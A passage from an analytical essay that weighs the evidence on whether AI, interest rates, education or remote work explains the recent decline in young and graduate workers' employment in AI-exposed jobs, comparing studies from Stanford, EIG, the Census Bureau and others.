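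This supports the essay, but it is hard to separate the effects of interest rates and AI this way. The Fed's rate was near zero before March 2022 and above 5% by the summer of 2023, and ChatGPT came out in between, so any lasting change in exposed jobs around that time will line up fairly well with both. The result also covers workers of all ages in very broad occupation groups, so it is better evidence about exposed workers in general than about 23-year-olds. Frank's team doesn't claim that interest rates were decisive, and lists other changes that hit the same jobs in 2022, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology and a US tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ. As evidence against both of these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that leaving out technology firms reduces the young workers' gap only from 19.3 to 16.6 points, and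 leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it.

The essay's argument fits less well with what happened after rates stopped rising. Rates peaked in the summer of 2023 and later came down, but young people's employment in exposed jobs fell faster. It dropped by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by around 4% a year after that, according to *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A lasting cut in hiring can reduce headcounts for several years, as the aging example shows, but that doesn't explain why the decline sped up. For interest rates to explain it, they would have to keep holding back hiring long after their peak, and more in exposed jobs than elsewhere.

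Comparing jobs within the same firm deals better with the funding problem, because a company that runs short of money will usually cut hiring for more than one kind of job. In the within-firm estimates by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as of June 2026, young people's employment was about 7% lower in the most exposed quintile, and about 11% lower in the fourth quintile, than in the least exposed. Both results are statistically significant, but they are smaller than the headline figure and have become less stable. When the sample rules of the first Canaries paper are applied to the improved data, the estimate for the most exposed quintile is less than half its August 2025 size and no longer significant, while the estimate for the fourth quintile has held up. So some of the gap remains after removing firm-wide shocks, but its size is uncertain.

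The most useful estimate of the role of interest rates comes from *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper on neither side of the debate. Tucker used government records that link workers to their employers and measured AI exposure by industry. Industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Even so, Tucker estimated that such changes could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative employment decline in those industries through mid-2025, though they didn't explain the rapid drop in hiring.

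Tucker found that hiring of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that their employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters. The immediate drop is evidence against interest rates as the cause, because they had already been rising for eight months. But it is also surprisingly early for an effect of AI, for the reasons Iscenko and Curto Millet give. Tucker's estimate leaves at least three quarters of the relative decline to other causes. AI may be one of them, and Tucker also discusses remote work and rising education levels.

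## Are graduates doing worse than other young people?

Recent graduates' unemployment has risen more than other young people's, but the share of them with a job hasn't fallen more. In EIG's March 2026 post, Ozimek and Goldschlag concluded that the real mystery is why young people of every education level are falling behind. Their case for using a different measure is convincing. They argue less convincingly that AI is an unlikely cause because people without degrees are struggling too.

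### Why the unemployment rate misleads

Ozimek and Goldschlag compared people aged 22 to 25 with and without degrees. In the year before their post, an unusually large number of those without degrees stopped looking for work, so they no longer counted as unemployed. The share of graduates working or looking for work was about the same as in mid-2023.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 young people without degrees, 80 work, 8 are looking for work and 12 are doing neither. The unemployment rate is 8 out of 88, or 9.1%. Then three workers lose their jobs and start looking, while four job-seekers stop looking. Unemployment falls to 7 out of 84, or 8.3%, even though the employment rate falls from 80% to 77%. If 100 graduates start in the same position and also lose three jobs, but none of them stops looking, their unemployment rate rises to 11 out of 88, or 12.5%. Judged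 by unemployment rates, only the graduates seem to be doing worse, although both groups lost the same number of jobs.

For this reason, Ozimek and Goldschlag prefer the employment rate. It fell for both groups, and slightly more for those without degrees. A rise in college enrollment could look like a weak job market, because students without jobs lower the employment rate even if they don't want work. But enrollment at these ages was about the same as three years earlier. Leaving students out made the results for people without degrees slightly worse compared with graduates.

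The employment rate also has a limitation. It counts a graduate who works in a café the same as one who works as a programmer, so it can't show whether graduates are finding the work they trained for.

### Does a problem for all young people rule out AI?

Ozimek and Goldschlag accept that AI can replace some workers without degrees, such as those in call centers and data entry, but conclude that there are too few such jobs to drive the youth labor market. Customer service representatives made up only 2.7% of employed 22-to-25-year-olds in 2018–2021, and data entry workers 0.2%. Even if AI had eliminated a third of those jobs, young people's employment would have fallen by only about 1%. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* draws a similar conclusion from unemployment, which has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees.

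EIG's calculation is too narrow because it covers only two occupations. The most exposed quintile in the Canaries paper also includes receptionists, bank tellers, office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and telemarketers, and many of these jobs don't require a degree. The two most exposed quintiles held about 57% of the age group's jobs in the ADP sample. That figure is too high for this purpose, since ADP's records overrepresent exposed occupations and the total includes accountants and software developers. AI may also never eliminate many of the exposed jobs. The share of young people's jobs at risk could be anywhere between EIG's 3% and Stanford's 57%, which is too wide a range to settle the argument.

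Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide more informative evidence by looking separately at occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. Young people's employment fell in the most AI-exposed of these occupations and grew in the least exposed, and a gap also appeared among workers up to age 30. So whatever is reducing employment in exposed jobs isn't affecting only graduates. However, total employment in the low-degree occupations rose, so in the ADP sample, at least, the decline in exposed jobs was too small to explain why fewer young people without degrees are working.

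Graduates who lose jobs to AI could also displace people without degrees. A reader commenting on the EIG post argued that a graduate who loses an office job can take one that would normally go to someone without a degree, but that person can't take the office job. Suppose AI eliminates five graduates' jobs and all five find work in shops, which then hire five fewer people without degrees. The employment rate stays the same for graduates and falls for people without degrees, even though AI replaced only graduates.

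EIG published some evidence against this two months later, though not as a reply to the comment. In *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the American Community Survey to check whether young graduates were leaving their usual fields. The share of computer science graduates working in computer and mathematical occupations was less than a percentage point lower in 2023–2024 than before the pandemic. They also identified the three most common occupation groups for each degree in 2015–2019 and checked what share of later graduates worked in them. That share had hardly changed, including for the degrees most exposed to AI.

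This makes a large shift into lower-level work before 2025 unlikely, but the occupation groups are very broad. Office and administrative support is one of the top three groups for computer science graduates, so a graduate who became an office clerk instead of a programmer would still count as working in a usual field. The data also end in 2024, and the gap in the Canaries paper has grown since then. Eckhardt and Goldschlag suggest that some graduates may stay unemployed longer while they wait for a job in their field.

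Hiring has been weak where AI has little influence, which is a better reason to doubt that AI explains the whole problem. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points to a slowdown in seasonal hiring of teenagers, even in the sectors least affected by AI. Displaced graduates probably didn't take many of those summer jobs.

### Are students avoiding AI-exposed degrees?

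Eckhardt and Goldschlag's May 2026 post was mainly about students. It began with a Lumina Foundation-Gallup poll in which 42% of bachelor's degree students said AI had made them reconsider their choice of degree, and 16% said they had already changed their field of study. The pollsters didn't ask whether they were moving toward AI or away from it.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag gave each of 39 groups of degrees an AI exposure score based on the jobs its graduates held in 2009–2019. Undergraduate enrollment in the most exposed degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science enrollment fell by 8% between 2024 and 2025, but growth in engineering and business, which are also highly exposed, more than made up for it. One reason for students to stay in the most exposed degrees is that their graduates earn the most.

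The comparison with 2017 includes five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how students have responded to AI. Between 2024 and 2025, enrollment tended to grow less in the more exposed degrees, though the relationship was not statistically significant. Enrollment also reflects students' expectations of the job market, which may be wrong.

Evidence on whether graduates with degrees exposed to AI find work is mixed. *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) cites Census Bureau economists who found that graduates from the most exposed tenth of majors became less likely to find initial employment after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with EIG's finding that graduates' mix of occupations has barely changed, because those who do find jobs could be working in the same fields as before. But Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite a study by Frank and colleagues, who used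 course syllabi to measure exposure and LinkedIn profiles to follow careers. They found that highly exposed students earned more and found jobs faster after ChatGPT came out, though LinkedIn profiles may miss some of the graduates who are struggling most.

The May post was still the latest AI article in EIG's newsletter archive in mid-June 2026.

### Is education a rival explanation or part of AI's effect?

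In their August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford cite EIG's March post, without disputing it, for its comparison with the CPS and its discussion of how to measure outcomes. The citation is in a footnote in a section on education, which mattered more to their results than interest rates or remote work did.

Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates narrowed the young workers' gap. At firms with records since 2018, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to 9 and was only weakly significant. At firms with records since 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

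One interpretation is that something other than AI has hurt jobs that require degrees. For example, employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared because the pandemic disrupted their education. Jobs that require degrees also tend to be highly exposed to AI, so a decline in graduate hiring would look like an effect of AI. If this interpretation is right, the smaller estimate is better.

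But education may also be the reason AI affects these jobs. The Stanford economists distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, gained through experience. If AI is best at replacing codified knowledge, it will do the most damage in jobs that rely on a college education. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates would then remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

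To look for this mechanism, the team had an OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles for how much they rely on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. This pattern fits the AI explanation, but it was no longer significant after adjusting for the share of graduates, so it can't be used to separate the effect of AI from other problems with graduate jobs.

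No occupation in the quintile least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates, so no graduate jobs with very low exposure can serve as a control group. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences by exposure. AI or something else could have hurt nearly all of these jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. AI's true effect could still be below 9 points, because other causes may account for some of what remains after the adjustment.

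These results also don't contradict EIG's finding about young people without degrees, because the two analyses group workers differently. The Stanford test classifies occupations by their usual share of graduates, while EIG classifies people by whether they have a degree. A graduate who works as a receptionist counts as a graduate in EIG's figures but as a worker in a low-degree occupation in Stanford's.

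### Could remote work be the cause?

Remote work has become the main alternative to AI as an explanation for graduates' problems. The idea is that beginners need more help than experienced workers, and managers find it harder to train them remotely. The Harvard economist David Deming told Gaines that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that remote work was a more likely cause than AI.

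*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel 2026) reports that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Emanuel, an economist at the New York Fed, and university coauthors Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais compared occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, with ones they can't, such as mechanical engineering. Young graduates' unemployment rose by almost a percentage point in the remote-capable occupations, while older workers' unemployment fell slightly. In the other occupations, the gap between younger and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for AI exposure.

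Data from a Fortune 500 company help explain why employers might avoid beginners. Workers there received more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and younger workers lost the most when they were apart. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. It returned to hiring them when the offices reopened, but continued to prefer experienced workers for teams spread across several locations. This is good evidence that distance can reduce junior hiring, but it comes from a single company.

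The 64% figure is much less certain. The researchers call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it attributes the extra unemployment in remote-capable occupations to remote work, although those occupations differ in other ways too. The overall rise in young graduates' unemployment was also small, at about 0.6 percentage points. The estimate stops in 2024, so it can't show why the gap in the Canaries paper grew afterwards.

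In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared remote work and AI as explanations for the decline in junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. According to Fortune (2026), they found that the junior share of new hires had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. When they included AI exposure and remote work in the same analysis, the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared.

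Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this test with ADP data and got the opposite result. With both AI exposure and remote work included, occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI had a 1.5-point larger fall in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025. Remote work no longer predicted a fall. The difference may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles rather than payroll records. They also define "junior" by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by the worker's age, so a 35-year-old in a junior role counts as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

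The Stanford result depends partly on using 2019 as the starting point. The junior share in more exposed occupations was also relatively low in 2018, about 0.6 points below its 2019 level. Measured from 2018, the decline by 2025 would be about 0.9 points instead of 1.5. Neither study settles which factor matters more.

The Stanford team's other tests make it unlikely that remote work explains the whole gap. Adjusting for the share of job postings that offer remote or hybrid work reduced the decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, more exposed occupations also did worse.

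Remote work may have started the decline and also made it easier for AI to continue it. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI could take over more easily. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

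But remote work doesn't explain the pattern Ozimek and Goldschlag described. Young people without degrees are less likely to have jobs they could do from home, yet their employment rate fell slightly more than graduates'. Remote work could have affected them indirectly if graduates took their jobs, but AI could have affected them in the same way.

### What happened to graduates in summer 2026?

By the summer of 2026, AI was more capable and more businesses were using it, so a new graduating class offered another test. Fairlie and Wu used the CPS to study 22-to-25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in school. They compared June through August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because young graduates' unemployment is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer. They found no statistically significant rise in young graduates' unemployment relative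 to either older graduates or young people without degrees.

They also partly addressed EIG's objection to the unemployment rate by adding graduates who weren't looking for work but said they wanted a job, which raised the rate by nearly two points. This broader rate didn't rise significantly in summer 2026 either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' job prospects in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a gradual effect of AI, because the earlier summers used for comparison include years when AI may already have been reducing hiring. The comparison with young people without degrees would also miss some of the damage if graduates were taking jobs from that group. Fairlie and Wu compared occupations and found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to the availability of remote work.
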